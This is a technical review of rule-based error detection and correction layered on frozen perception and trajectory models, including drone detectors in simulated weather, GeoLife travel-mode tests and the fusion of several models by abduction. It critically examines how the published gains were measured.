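Contradictory labels are the most convincing example of an invariant condition, and Shakarian and colleagues say that logical inconsistency clearly qualifies. If a model outputs both "tank" and "2S19", at least one label is wrong in any distribution. But error detection is defined for one class at a time, and a shift can change which label is usually wrong. Suppose that on the old data "tank" was wrong in 75 of 100 clashes, and 15% of all "tank" labels were wrong. If the new images make fine labels such as "2S19" much less reliable,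 "tank" might be wrong in only 10 of 100 clashes. The clash would no longer be error detecting for "tank", even though every clash still contained an error. It would still be error detecting for "2S19", which must be wrong in at least 90 of the 100 clashes, unless more than 90% of all "2S19" labels were wrong.

Rules about object size are less likely to hold on new data. A designer might measure the average area of a vehicle in drone pictures of a city full of pickup trucks, then flag any "vehicle" box with less than half that area. In a city of small cars and scooters, many of the flagged boxes would be correct. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* describes expectations about size as knowledge that does not carry over to genuinely new scenes.

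### The exact change in precision

The earlier formula for the gain in precision, which Shakarian and colleagues proved as a theorem about conditional probabilities, is as true after a shift as before, provided that all its quantities come from the new data. In terms of error rates, it is

gain in precision = q / (1 − q) × (e_f − e)

Here q is the share of the class's labels that the condition flags, e_f is the error rate among the flagged labels and e is the error rate among all of them. The first factor is the ratio of flagged to unflagged labels. It is never negative, so a rule raises precision only if the labels it flags are wrong more often than average. The table applies this to 200 "drive" labels, of which a condition flags 30. (The numbers are invented.)

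| Situation | All labels: share wrong | Flagged labels: share wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 25% | 80% | 0.75 → 0.85 |
| Model worse, rule as accurate as before | 50% | 80% | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Model much worse, rule as accurate as before | 80% | 80% | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Model almost always wrong, rule as accurate as before | 90% | 80% | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| Both worse | 40% | 30% | 0.60 → 0.58 |
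| Easier data, rule less accurate | 10% | 40% | 0.90 → 0.95 |

A rule that is still right 80% of the time can therefore help, do harm or have no effect, depending on the base model. In the last row, the rule is wrong more often than right but still raises precision. However, it also erases 18 of the 180 correct labels (10%), compared with 6 of 150 (4%) on the old data. The recall budget (ε) cannot prevent this, because the learner enforces it only on the data it learns from.

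The theorem converts error rates into a change in precision. It holds for bad conditions as well as good ones, and it does not establish that any condition is invariant. Users still have to assume, or check by measurement, that the flagged labels will be wrong more often than average on new data.

Shakarian and colleagues suggest a way to estimate how much deterioration a condition can tolerate. If its confidence is 80% and stays within 10 percentage points of that, the condition remains error detecting until the model's overall error rate exceeds 70%. The 10 points are hard to justify, because a margin calculated from the old sample reflects that sample's size and doesn't measure how far a new city or a snowstorm might move the true rate.

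### Six detectors in simulated weather

The drone pictures that Ngu and colleagues generated form a dataset called Multiple Distribution Shift – Aerial (MDS-A), which they designed to vary the weather while keeping the type of scene constant. According to Arizona State University's *Error Correction through Multimodal Interpretable Meta Conditions*, the pictures show random positions in the simulator's city environment. The simulator, AirSim, has separate intensity settings for rain, snow, fog, maple leaves and dust. The three test sets have 1,000 pictures and between 11,117 and 12,558 labelled objects each and, unlike the training sets, can have several settings high at once. (A later extension added twelve more test sets.)

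All six object detectors used the DeTR design. On 100 new pictures with familiar weather, they performed about equally well, with precision between 0.73 and 0.76 and recall between 0.62 and 0.70. All six did worse in mixed weather. The no-weather detector had the lowest precision on every test set.

Visual difference alone was a poor predictor of which detector would fail. The researchers also measured this difference, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. They cited the fog training set, at 73.3, as an example of a large shift. Yet on the first test set the fog detector had a precision of 0.56, far above the no-weather detector's 0.35.

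They then ran DetRuleLearn with ε set to 0.5 on the pictures used to train each detector. They used no pictures from the mixed-weather test sets to learn the rules. The table below gives the results for the no-weather detector. Its last two columns are estimates calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Boxes flagged | Flagged boxes that were wrong |
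|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.31 → 0.36 | about 48% | about 95% |
| 2 | 0.16 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.21 | about 72% | about 98% |
| 3 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.41 | about 34% | about 79% |

On every test set, the flagged boxes were wrong more often than average; the overall error rates were 65%, 84% and 50%. The gain was largest on the second set, even though flagged boxes there were wrong only about 14 percentage points more often than average. The rules flagged between two and three boxes on that set for every one they kept, and the formula multiplies the difference in error rates by that ratio.

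This is good evidence that rules learned in clear weather can still find errors in bad weather, but it does not show that each condition is invariant. The published scores combine four classes and all the conditions, so a harmful rule for one class could go unnoticed. Ngu and colleagues also do not report how the rules performed on new pictures without weather effects, so it is unclear how much the rules' confidence changed with the shift.

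The improvement is also less useful than it looks. With the rules, the no-weather detector had the highest precision of the six on the first test set, but the other five had about twice its recall or more. The maple-leaf detector would be the better choice if both were available, since its F1 was 0.57 without rules, compared with 0.36 for the no-weather detector with them.

Recall fell by much less than the 0.5 that ε allows, which Ngu and colleagues consider noteworthy. The comparison means little here, because the no-weather detector's recall was at most 0.35 before the drop and so could not have fallen by 0.5. Also, ε limits the loss of recall on the old data and does not predict the loss on new data.

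Two later studies give some further evidence of stability. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues found that higher values of ε generally led to higher precision and lower recall on the first test set, as on unshifted data. In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, the precision of the embedding-based error detectors was fairly steady across 15 test sets of very different difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.09 depending on the object detector. But steady confidence is not enough by itself, because the benefit also depends on the overall error rate, as the table of invented cases shows.

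### Why three of the detectors did not change

The rules had no visible effect on the maple-leaf, rain and fog detectors, although these detectors made many errors. The study does not list the conditions in each learned rule, so the cause is uncertain.

The detectors may have made too few mistakes on their own training pictures for the rule learner to learn from. The later abduction study, which trained detectors of the same design on these sets, lists 500 passes through the data. After that many passes, a detector may get nearly all its training pictures right. This cannot be the full explanation if the software follows the published algorithm, which keeps adding conditions that fit the recall budget even when they catch no errors. The conditions it added for these detectors may have held for very few boxes. For example, overlaps between pedestrians and vehicles could be rare.

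The kind of error may matter too. The no-weather detector had never seen snow or falling leaves, and might have drawn boxes around them or around patches of ground they had changed. A crude colour check could catch such boxes. Detectors trained with weather effects may have learned to ignore them, leaving subtler errors that the available conditions did not cover.

A third possibility is that ε was too large. If a detector finds fewer than half of the objects in a class, its recall for that class cannot fall by 0.5, even if the rules erase every label. Every condition then stays within the limit, and the published algorithm adds them all. If this happened for a class in which the no-weather detector was especially poor, the rules may have raised precision by removing most of that class's labels instead of picking out individual errors. Counting the flagged boxes by class and condition would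 show whether this happened, and the dataset and detectors are public.

The experiment also illustrates a general problem with learning rules from data on which the model does well. The condition "more than half of the box is white" might be an excellent sign of error in a snowstorm. But if it never holds in the weather-free pictures, its support there is zero and its confidence is undefined, so the learner has no evidence for or against it. Conversely, a condition might identify the few errors that remain after training, such as partly hidden cars, but not help detect the many that snow causes.

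Xi and colleagues allow the rules to be learned from any samples with known labels, and they expect that in some uses these samples will differ significantly from the model's training data. MDS-A would make it easy to test rules learned this way. A researcher could run the no-weather detector on the labelled snow and fog training pictures, where it should make more errors, learn rules from those errors, and then test the rules in mixed weather. If these rules caught more errors than rules learned in clear weather, designers could prepare for a shift by deliberately degrading some of their labelled data.

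### True rules with misread inputs

A rule can be true in every distribution and still give wrong results if the shift affects the program that evaluates its conditions. Earlier work on learning rules from the outputs of frozen networks shows this. *FFNSL* (Feed-Forward Neural-Symbolic Learner, also written FF-NSL), by Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), combined a trained network with a program for inductive logic programming.

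In one task, four players each play a card, and the highest card in the first player's suit wins. A network trained on a standard deck read the rank and suit of each card. The rule learner received these readings and the winner of each hand, but not the rules of the game. It chose the set of rules with the lowest total score, which added the length of the rules to a penalty for each hand they failed to explain. The penalty depended on the network's least confident reading. If its confidence in the four cards was 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94, the penalty for failing to explain that hand was 81 points.

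The researchers then replaced a growing share of the cards with ones from other decks, including "adversarial" decks with standard cards in the background to mislead the network. They tested the learned rules alone, on hands whose cards were all read correctly. With up to 90% of the training data shifted, the rules were far more accurate than a random forest or a neural network trained on the same number of hands. This is partly because many misreadings don't change the winner. If the first player leads a heart, for example, it doesn't matter if another player's eight of spades is read as a five of spades. The true rule therefore still fit many of the hands, and the learner needed only a few good examples to find it.

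When the test cards also came from the new decks, the accuracy of the whole system fell roughly in line with the share of shifted cards. The rules of the game had not changed, but the system's network was misreading the cards. On one adversarial deck, the random forest and neural network baselines overtook the system once more than about 80% of the cards were shifted. They did so by mostly predicting that player 1 would win, which was true of 38.6% of the test hands.

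The results were similar for photographs of rooms, where the rules had to group scenes such as "bedroom" under headings such as "home". Blurring, recolouring and rotating the pictures cut the network's accuracy from 87% to 11%. The learner still found the correct grouping when up to half of its training pictures were altered, but the researchers ran this test only once.

The network's confidence often did not indicate when it was wrong. On a Captain America deck, an ordinary network identified only 7% of the cards correctly, but 96% of its predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95. A network designed to estimate uncertainty was about as inaccurate on that deck, but only 10% of its predictions had confidence that high. In the card game, using the ordinary network's confidence to set the penalties was no better than giving every hand the same penalty.

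Cunnington and colleagues studied rules that solve a task rather than flag errors, and their learner had correct answers for the shifted data. An EDCR rule learned before a shift is learned without such answers. The lesson about inputs still applies, though. "This track follows a railway" is a sound reason to doubt the label "bus", but the condition will be wrong if a new phone records positions 50 metres from the true ones. Conditions that depend on other neural networks are especially at risk, because the same snow or fog can cause errors in both those networks and the base model.

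### Monitoring a rule with few labels

A rule can stop working for many reasons, so someone has to check it during use. The share of labels it flags is easy to track, because that doesn't require knowing the correct labels. IQT's *detecting shifts in your data* describes the same idea for a model's predictions. A digit classifier will sometimes label five handwritten digits in a row as 3s, but five hundred in a row should make an observer suspicious. Likewise, if a rule that used to flag 15% of "drive" labels begins to flag 40%, something has probably changed.

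The flagging rate alone is not enough to tell whether a rule still works. In MDS-A, the rules flagged between about a third and almost three quarters of the no-weather detector's boxes, and they raised precision every time. A similar increase in the flagging rate could also come from a size limit that had begun to reject correct labels.

To check whether a rule still detects errors on new data, a reviewer needs the correct labels for a random sample of flagged outputs and another of unflagged ones. Comparing the two groups is enough, because flagged labels are wrong more often than average exactly when they are wrong more often than unflagged ones. If 40 of 50 flagged labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If only 10 of 50 unflagged labels are wrong, the rule is clearly still useful. Smaller differences take far more labels to detect. Telling a 60% error rate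 from a 50% one with conventional statistical reliability takes nearly 400 labels from each group.

User complaints cannot replace these samples, because users never see the labels that the layer has erased and so cannot report that some of them were correct. The system has to record the original labels, and a person has to check some of them.

A reviewer can also test a rule on a random sample of known errors. Shakarian and colleagues proved that an error-detecting condition must be at least as common among a model's wrong labels for a class as among all its labels for that class. If a condition holds for 30% of all "drive" labels but only 20% of the wrong ones, the labels it flags are wrong less often than average, and the rule lowers precision. The 30% figure comes from unlabelled data, so the reviewer only needs to examine errors.

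Reviewers should also track how well the whole system performs. Chuprov and colleagues call for research on how error-detection performance relates to overall performance, since accurate detection can still make the final output worse if no good replacement label is available. Shakarian and colleagues leave open whether new conditions could be learned during use, as data from a new distribution arrive. Removing an old condition is simpler, because an engineer who finds that it no longer detects errors can delete it from the rule without retraining the base model.

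## Zero-shot and few-shot results for classes missing from training

Snow and fog make familiar objects harder to recognise, but a class absent from training is not on the base model's list of labels. Xi and colleagues studied this case because they were building software for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, to analyse movement in unfamiliar places. Training data might lack some local forms of travel, such as paid scooters, auto-rickshaws in South Asia or boats in Venice.

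The researchers had no labelled data from the places where the software would run, so they simulated the problem by removing two familiar classes from a public dataset.

### Removing "walk" and "drive" from GeoLife

Microsoft Research's *GeoLife GPS Trajectories* contains tracks that 182 people recorded between April 2007 and August 2012. The 2023 version of the study by Xi and colleagues used data from 69 of these people. The software divided the journeys into segments of 40 GPS points and padded shorter segments with zeros. It then calculated the speed, acceleration, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and change of heading along each segment. The base models received only these four series.

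The researchers trained the CNN, LRCN and LRCNa models only on bike, bus and train tracks, leaving out "walk" and "drive". The test data contained all five classes and did not overlap with the training data. The base models could not label any walk or drive tracks correctly.

The rule layer used both detection and correction rules. In the *zero-shot* test, it learned them from the same reduced data as the base models. In the *few-shot* tests, it also learned from some labelled walks and drives, while the base models stayed unchanged.

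| Version of the study | Share of "walk" and "drive" samples added | Reported gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | 6.41% (LRCNa), 8.51% (LRCN), 7.76% (CNN) |
| 2025 | 20% | 17–18% for all three, to about 0.65 |
| 2023 | None | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 30% | 21.3% |
| 2023 | Not stated | 23.9% |

The two versions describe the same design, and the later one does not explain why the zero-shot gain is larger. Neither reports how much the results vary between runs, so the difference between the versions is the only hint of that variation.

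The study also removed only one of the ten possible pairs of classes. Walking is slower than the other four modes, which may make it unusually easy to separate. A scooter in a real city could be much harder to tell from a bicycle or a car.

### Relative gains or percentage points

The 8.51% gain is probably relative, meaning that accuracy rose to 1.0851 times its old value rather than by 8.51 percentage points. Both versions give relative gains for the tests with all classes present, and a caption in the 2023 version defines those figures as percent change.

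If the missing-class gains are also relative, the base models must have started at an accuracy of about 0.55, since a few-shot gain of 17% to 18% brought them to 0.65. The zero-shot gains would then be about 3.5 percentage points for LRCNa, 4.7 for LRCN and 4.3 for the CNN, with final accuracies between 0.59 and 0.60. If the reported gains are in percentage points instead, the starting accuracy was 0.47 or 0.48.

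The 2025 summary somewhat confusingly describes the 8.51% as an improvement in "unseen movement accuracy". It cannot be a relative gain on the unseen classes alone, because the base model's accuracy on those classes is zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The main text reports the few-shot result in terms of overall accuracy.

The same three designs had an accuracy of about 0.75 when trained on all five classes, so removing two classes lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The zero-shot rules recovered about a fifth of that loss, and the rules that used 20% of the samples from the missing classes recovered about half.

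### How to score "unknown"

Xi and colleagues report that the zero-shot rules never relabelled a track as "walk" or "drive", and they attribute the higher accuracy to detection. But detection alone cannot raise accuracy as ordinarily defined, because it only changes labels to "unknown", which is never a track's correct label.

An invented example shows how much the scoring matters. Suppose 40 of 100 tracks come from unseen classes, and the base model labels 50 of the 100 correctly. The rules flag 20 of the unseen tracks and 5 of the correctly labelled ones.

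| Scoring method | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" is always wrong | 50/100 = 0.50 | 45/100 = 0.45 |
| "Unknown" is right for a track from an unseen class | 50/100 = 0.50 | (45 + 20)/100 = 0.65 |
| Tracks marked "unknown" are left out | 50/100 = 0.50 | 45/75 = 0.60 |

Depending on the method, the same 25 flags lower accuracy by 5 points, raise it by 15 or raise it by 10. The paper does not state which method it used.

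Correction among the three known classes could have raised ordinary accuracy a little, but it is unlikely to explain the whole zero-shot gain, especially the CNN's 4.3 points. When all five classes were present, the complete rule layer added at most 1.3 points on non-overlapping data and nothing for the CNN. Most likely, the researchers either gave credit for "unknown" or left the flagged tracks out of the accuracy calculation. Running their public code with each scoring method would settle the question.

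Giving credit for "unknown" is reasonable if a person will look at the rejected tracks, or if a wrong label would do damage later, but it is misleading if the user needs to know how people travelled. Two figures would be clearer than one accuracy score. In the example, these are the 50% of unseen tracks that the layer rejected and the 10% of correct labels that it lost.

The zero-shot rules seem to have missed most tracks from the unseen classes or raised many false alarms, even if "unknown" counts as a correct label for those tracks. If the CNN was right about 80% of the tracks from the three classes it was trained on, an overall accuracy of 0.55 would mean that about 31 of every 100 test tracks were walks or drives. The rules could then gain 4.3 points by flagging just 14% of those tracks with no false alarms, or by flagging more of them and losing some correct labels.

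If the CNN's detector had performed as well on the missing classes as it reportedly did with all classes present, accuracy with credit for "unknown" would have been about 0.85 instead of 0.60, and higher still with the flagged tracks left out. The near-perfect detection scores therefore do not hold for classes that neither the base model nor the rule learner has seen.

### What rules can do without examples of a new class

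A detection rule learned without walks can flag a walk only if one of its conditions holds. The learner chose those conditions because they found errors among bikes, buses and trains.

The speed conditions show how uneven this can be. A car that travels faster than any bus in the training data will trigger the condition for "bus". A walk is slower than all the limits, so it will trigger none of the conditions unless there are GPS errors.

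The extra single-class classifiers are not much more dependable. If the base model labels a walk "bike" and the bike classifier does not, the conflict can reveal the error. But a bike classifier trained without walks has learned only how bike journeys differ from bus and train journeys, so it may give a slow track with frequent turns a higher score than a real bike journey.

A designer who expects pedestrians could add a condition such as "the speed never exceeds 8 km/h", but the learner still needs evidence that the condition signals errors. Suppose the base model labels 100 training tracks "bike" and the condition holds for 4 of them, all real bike journeys in heavy traffic. The condition then catches no errors and removes 4 correct labels, so DetRuleLearn would add it only if some of the recall budget remained after it had added the more useful conditions.

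Now suppose the researchers add 20 labelled walks to the data for rule learning. The base model labels all 20 "bike", and the condition holds for 18 of them. It now flags 22 "bike" labels, of which 18 are wrong, so its confidence is 0.82. The learner has good reason to include it in the detection rule for "bike", and the same evidence supports a correction rule:

`corr_walk(X) ← pred_bike(X) ∧ cond_slow(X)`

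This rule gives the right label to 18 walks and the wrong label to 4 bike journeys. The net gain is 14 correctly labelled tracks under ordinary accuracy, which gives no credit for "unknown". The complete system can now label tracks as "walk", although the base model still has no output for that class.

### Why correction is easier for a new class

Relabelling tracks among known classes brought only small gains on GeoLife. Shakarian and colleagues attribute this to the limits of reclassification, which depend on the existing precision of the class the tracks are moved into.

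If the base model never outputs a class, its precision for that class is zero divided by zero, and the software has to substitute some value. If that value is zero, any pair of a predicted class and a condition passes CorrRuleLearn's first test as long as the pair is right at least once. Recall for the new class also starts at zero, so it can only rise.

This may be why adding samples of the missing classes raised accuracy by about 10 points, while correction with all classes present raised it by little more than one point. The base model misclassified every walk and drive, so relabelling them could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Relabelling could do so only for bikes, buses and trains that met the same conditions.

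The rule still needs a condition that separates the new class from the others. Speed may be enough to identify walks, but cars and buses use the same roads at similar speeds. Suppose a condition shows that 30 tracks are probably not buses, and 12 of them are car journeys, 10 are train journeys and 8 are bike journeys. A correction rule that relabels all 30 as "drive" would be right for only 40% of them. Leaving them as "unknown" would fit the evidence better, but the published algorithm might accept the rule because "drive" has no earlier precision for it to exceed.

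The extra classifiers make the few-shot result harder to interpret. A designer who has labelled drives can train a small network to recognise them and use its output as a condition. The correction rule then passes on that network's prediction, and most of the improvement comes from the new network. The study does not specify whether the researchers trained classifiers for "walk" and "drive" on the added samples. If they did, the system gained newly trained networks even though the base models stayed fixed, and the natural comparison would be fine-tuning the base model on the same samples.

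Xi and colleagues call the added samples "few-shot samples from the unseen data", which could mean walks and drives set aside from the training data or taken from the test data. If the same tracks were used both to learn the rules and to measure accuracy, the measured accuracy would be too high.

### "Zero-shot" and "few-shot" in other research

"Zero-shot" and "few-shot" have weaker meanings here than they usually do. In *Anomaly Detection and Zero-Shot Learning with Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Nguyen, Zockoll and colleagues describe zero-shot learning as a machine learning to recognise objects it has not seen before. Many methods do this by linking known and new classes through a shared description. For example, a model that recognises horses and stripes could identify a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes", without having trained on any pictures of zebras.

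In the GeoLife experiments, "zero-shot" means that the rule learner received no samples of the missing classes, walking and driving. The rules had no description of either class and could not output its label, so they could only reject a label the classifier had been trained on. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar setting, in which the machine first recognises an unseen object as an anomaly.

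Someone could write a correction rule that is zero-shot in the usual sense, such as "a track labelled 'bike' that never exceeds 8 km/h is a walk", which identifies a new class from a description alone. EDCR's rule format can express this rule, but the learner could not test it without labelled walks. The 2023 version contains a similar statement, that a track faster than every train in the data must be a drive, but it depended on labelled drives. It also reflects a peculiarity of this dataset, in which the fastest recorded train reached only about three quarters of the fastest car's speed.

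"Few-shot" usually means a small number of examples, typically 5 to 100 per class according to *Zero-Shot Learning*, an introductory guide from the company Lightly. Xi and colleagues instead report a percentage of the available samples. For a class with 2,000 labelled tracks, 20% would be 400, which is more than most people would call "few". The result may still matter to someone who can label several hundred new tracks but cannot change the base model. Plotting accuracy against the number of labelled tracks, starting at five or ten, would make the results comparable with other few-shot research.

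### Confidence scores as a simpler way to reject new classes

*Open-set recognition* means recognising known classes while rejecting samples from unknown ones. *Out-of-distribution detection* is the broader task of identifying inputs that differ from the training data, whether or not their class is new. Both fields predate EDCR, and their simplest method needs no rules.

A neural classifier usually converts its raw class scores into numbers that add up to 1, with a function called *softmax*:

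p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score for class k, and the sum runs over all known classes. The standard baseline takes the largest p_k as the model's confidence and returns "unknown" if that confidence is below a threshold. Suppose the raw scores for bike, bus and train are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax turns them into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.7, the baseline would return "unknown" instead of "bike".

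This method can fail because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves none for "something else". If a walk produces raw scores of 6 for "bike" and 1 and 0 for "bus" and "train", the confidence for "bike" is 0.99. Those scores mean that the track looks much more like a bike than like a bus or a train, which may well be true of a walk. Confidence can also be high on distorted examples of known classes, as it was for the altered playing cards in the study by Cunnington and colleagues.

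Researchers often set the confidence threshold so that 95% of samples from known classes pass, then measure how many samples from unseen classes also pass. Another common measure, the *AUROC*, is the chance that a random sample from a known class has higher confidence than a random sample from an unseen class. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Both measures avoid the ambiguity in the GeoLife results because neither depends on how "unknown" counts towards accuracy. An EDCR rule that returns only "accept" or "reject" has no AUROC of its own, but researchers can compare it with a confidence threshold that passes the same share of known samples.

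Xi and colleagues did not report such a comparison. They mention the one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the known data and rejects anything outside it. They say EDCR differs because its rules can explain a decision and build on an existing model. Those are real advantages, but they do not show that rules find more unseen tracks. The paper also sets aside methods that train on several kinds of data to prepare for a shift, because EDCR's intended users would have little training data for new kinds of movement. That reason does not apply to a confidence threshold, which needs no such data.

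An easy and fair test would compare the rules with a baseline that rejects the same number of tracks, choosing those with the lowest confidence. In the example with 100 tracks, the rules reject 25, of which 20 belong to unseen classes. Rejecting 25 at random would catch 10 unseen tracks on average and lose 12 or 13 correct labels, for an accuracy of 0.475 if "unknown" counts as correct for unseen classes. The rules would have to beat both the confidence baseline and random choice to justify the additional classifiers. A user could still prefer the rules at equal accuracy, because "faster than any bus" is a more useful reason for a rejection than "confidence 0.66".

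The two approaches can also work together, since a low confidence score can be a condition in a rule. The 2023 version already discusses cut-offs of this kind. Its appendix recommends trusting an older model's label only when the score exceeds 0.9 instead of 0.5, and otherwise using a newer model. (The appendix states that the stricter cut-off raises the true positive rate from about 0.65 to 0.8, but a stricter cut-off cannot find more members of a class. These figures probably refer to precision.)

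For future work, Xi and colleagues suggest conditions based on *conformal prediction*. This method uses labelled samples to set cut-offs so that the accepted labels include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. If no known class passes its cut-off, the sample may belong to a new class. However, the 95% rate applies only when new samples resemble the labelled ones, so it does not measure how often the method will detect a new class such as a scooter or a boat.

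No established benchmark exists yet for such comparisons. In a 2026 keynote, Shakarian called benchmarks for artificial metacognition "nascent" and named MDS-A, a dataset of simulated drone pictures, as one of the few available. Its weather conditions vary, but it has the same four classes in training and testing. Researchers could extend the missing-class test beyond GPS tracks by retraining the dataset's object detectors without "vehicle" or "construction".

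## Combining several frozen models to recover lost recall

When a detection rule removes a correct label, recall falls, as it did for the snow detector that Ngu and colleagues tested in mixed weather. But if another detector has labelled the same object correctly, its label can replace the one removed.

In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues run several trained detectors on the same pictures and work out which detector to trust for which class. The metal-price study by Lee and colleagues used other networks only to overrule one chosen base model. The newer method does not need a "lead model", according to keynote slides from Syracuse University (2026). The detectors stay frozen, and each one's error rules come from its own training pictures. The method therefore needs no labelled data from the new environment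 and assumes nothing about how the detectors perform together.

### Which model to trust for which class

Abduction means reasoning from observations to the assumptions that best explain them. Here the observations are the detectors' labels, and a typical assumption is "trust the snow detector when it outputs 'vehicle'", written accept(snow, vehicle). Six detectors and four classes give 24 such assumptions. Each can be accepted or rejected, so there are about 16.8 million combinations, called hypotheses.

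Three kinds of rule connect a hypothesis to the final labels:

`error(i, c, ω) ← (f_i(ω) = c) ∧ cond(ω)`

`assign(c, ω) ← ¬error(i, c, ω) ∧ (f_i(ω) = c) ∧ accept(i, c)`

`¬assign(c', ω) ← assign(c, ω)`

Here ω is an object, f_i(ω) is the class that model i gives it, and ¬ means "not". The first rule is an ordinary EDCR detection rule for one model and one class. The second assigns class c to an object if some trusted model gives it that class and no error rule flags that prediction. Under the third, an object cannot have more than one class. This is the only domain knowledge the method uses to judge consistency.

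The best hypothesis H is the one that assigns the most labels while keeping contradictions within the *inconsistency budget*, δ:

maximise Pred(H), subject to Inc(H) ≤ δ

Pred(H) is the number of labels assigned, and Inc(H) is the rate of contradictions. Without Pred(H), the safest hypothesis would be to trust no model, since that never leads to a contradiction. In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, Leiva, Ma and colleagues argue that more assignments also mean fewer suspected errors, as one would expect from well-trained models.

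Hu and colleagues also used abduction to repair outputs, but for a single network trained to flag its own errors. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues apply abduction only after all training is finished. They contrast this with an earlier method of combining models, which needed training samples from the new environment.

### Two models and three objects

Suppose that models A and B look at a picture with three objects. (The example is invented.)

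| Object | True class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vehicle | vehicle, flagged as an error | vehicle |
| 2 | construction | construction | nature |
| 3 | construction | construction | no box |

The flag on object 1 is a false alarm. After the error rules have run, model A has two correct labels left and model B has one, so their recall is 2/3 and 1/3. Four labels remain in total, and the two for object 2 contradict each other. These are the main options:

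| Hypothesis | Labels assigned | Contradictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust both models for every class | 4 | 1 | Object 2 has two labels |
| Do not trust B for "nature" | 3 | 0 | All three objects right |
| Do not trust A for "construction" | 2 | 0 | Object 1 right, object 2 wrong, object 3 missed |

With δ at 0.1, the first hypothesis contains too many contradictions, and the second assigns more labels than the third. The method therefore chooses the second and reaches a recall of 3/3, because model B restores the label that model A's error rule removed by mistake.

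The choice depends on a count of labels, though, not on evidence about which model is right. Rejecting "nature" from model B removes one label, while rejecting "construction" from model A removes two. Suppose model B labels two more objects "nature", and model A detects neither. Rejecting "nature" from B still leaves three labels, but rejecting "construction" from A now leaves four. The method would therefore reject "construction" from A, which gives object 2 the wrong label and object 3 none.

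δ also has a different meaning in each paper. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues define the contradiction rate as the share of objects with conflicting labels, which is 1/3 in the original example. Leiva, Ma and colleagues divide the number of conflicts by the number of assigned labels, which gives 1/4. At δ = 0.3, only the second definition would allow trusting both models for everything.

### The exact method, the fast method and the tie-breaker

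The exact method is an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. For each object and class, one unknown records whether the object receives that class. Others record whether the program excludes a model for a class, whether it considers a label, and whether two labels for an object conflict. A standard solver finds the values that assign the most labels within the budget. The problem is NP-hard in general, but the solver handled the instances in both studies.

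The constraints in the paper by Leiva, Ma and colleagues are looser than the logical rules. They stop the program from using labels from an excluded model-class pair, but don't force it to use the labels from an accepted pair. In the example, the program could accept "construction" from model A for object 3 but ignore it for object 2, where it would keep "nature" from model B. That solution also has three labels and no contradictions, so the solver may return it instead of the correct one. Unless the software contains a constraint that the paper omits, the program chooses labels object by object. The constraints also require every object to receive at least one class, so the program cannot label an object "unknown".

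The second method is a *heuristic search*, a greedy procedure that gives up the guarantee of the best answer for speed. It begins with an empty set of accepted labels and takes the model-class pairs one at a time:

1. Filter the pair's labels with the error rules learned at each value of the recall budget ε. A larger ε removes more labels.
2. Add each filtered group to the accepted set in turn and calculate the contradiction rate.
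3. Among the groups that keep this rate within δ, choose the one that makes the accepted set largest, and keep it permanently.
4. If no group fits, accept nothing from this pair.

With six models, four classes and 11 values of ε, this takes only 264 checks. But the result can depend on the order of the pairs. In the example, if the search begins with model A, it accepts both "construction" labels and later rejects "nature". If it begins with model B, it accepts "nature" first and then must reject "construction", unless some value of ε removes only the conflicting label.

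Either method can leave an object with two labels, because δ permits some contradictions. The *tie-breaker* then keeps the label from the model with the highest confidence, even though that model may be wrong.

Leiva, Ngu and colleagues tested both methods with and without the tie-breaker. Removing it lowered the F1 of the heuristic search by 10% to 17% but did not change the integer program's results. This is surprising because the integer program gains by using its whole budget for contradictions. The explanation may be that the software reasons about one picture at a time, as the paper describes. A δ of 0.1 would then allow no contradictions in a picture with fewer than ten labels, so the tie-breaker would have nothing to settle.

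### Large gains in the first study

Leiva, Ngu and colleagues tested the method on 15 mixed-weather test sets: the three from MDS-A and 12 new ones. The new sets differ in how many of the five weather effects are strong at once, from one to all five. The detectors were again six DeTR networks.

The table gives F1 for some of the sets, and its last row gives the mean over all 15. Both abductive methods include the tie-breaker.

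| Test set | Best single detector | Average detector | Majority vote | Integer program | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-A 1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| MDS-A 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| One strong effect (UM 1) | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Two strong effects (BM 1) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| All effects (AM 1) | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
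| One very strong effect (HUM 1) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Mean of all 15 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The integer program had the highest F1 on every set, tying for first on MDS-A 1. The published summary reports average relative gains over the best single detector of 13.6% in F1 (about 5 points) and 16.6% in accuracy. This is a demanding comparison because a user in unfamiliar weather would not know beforehand which detector was best. The heuristic search was less consistent, beating the best detector on eight sets, tying on three and doing worse on four.

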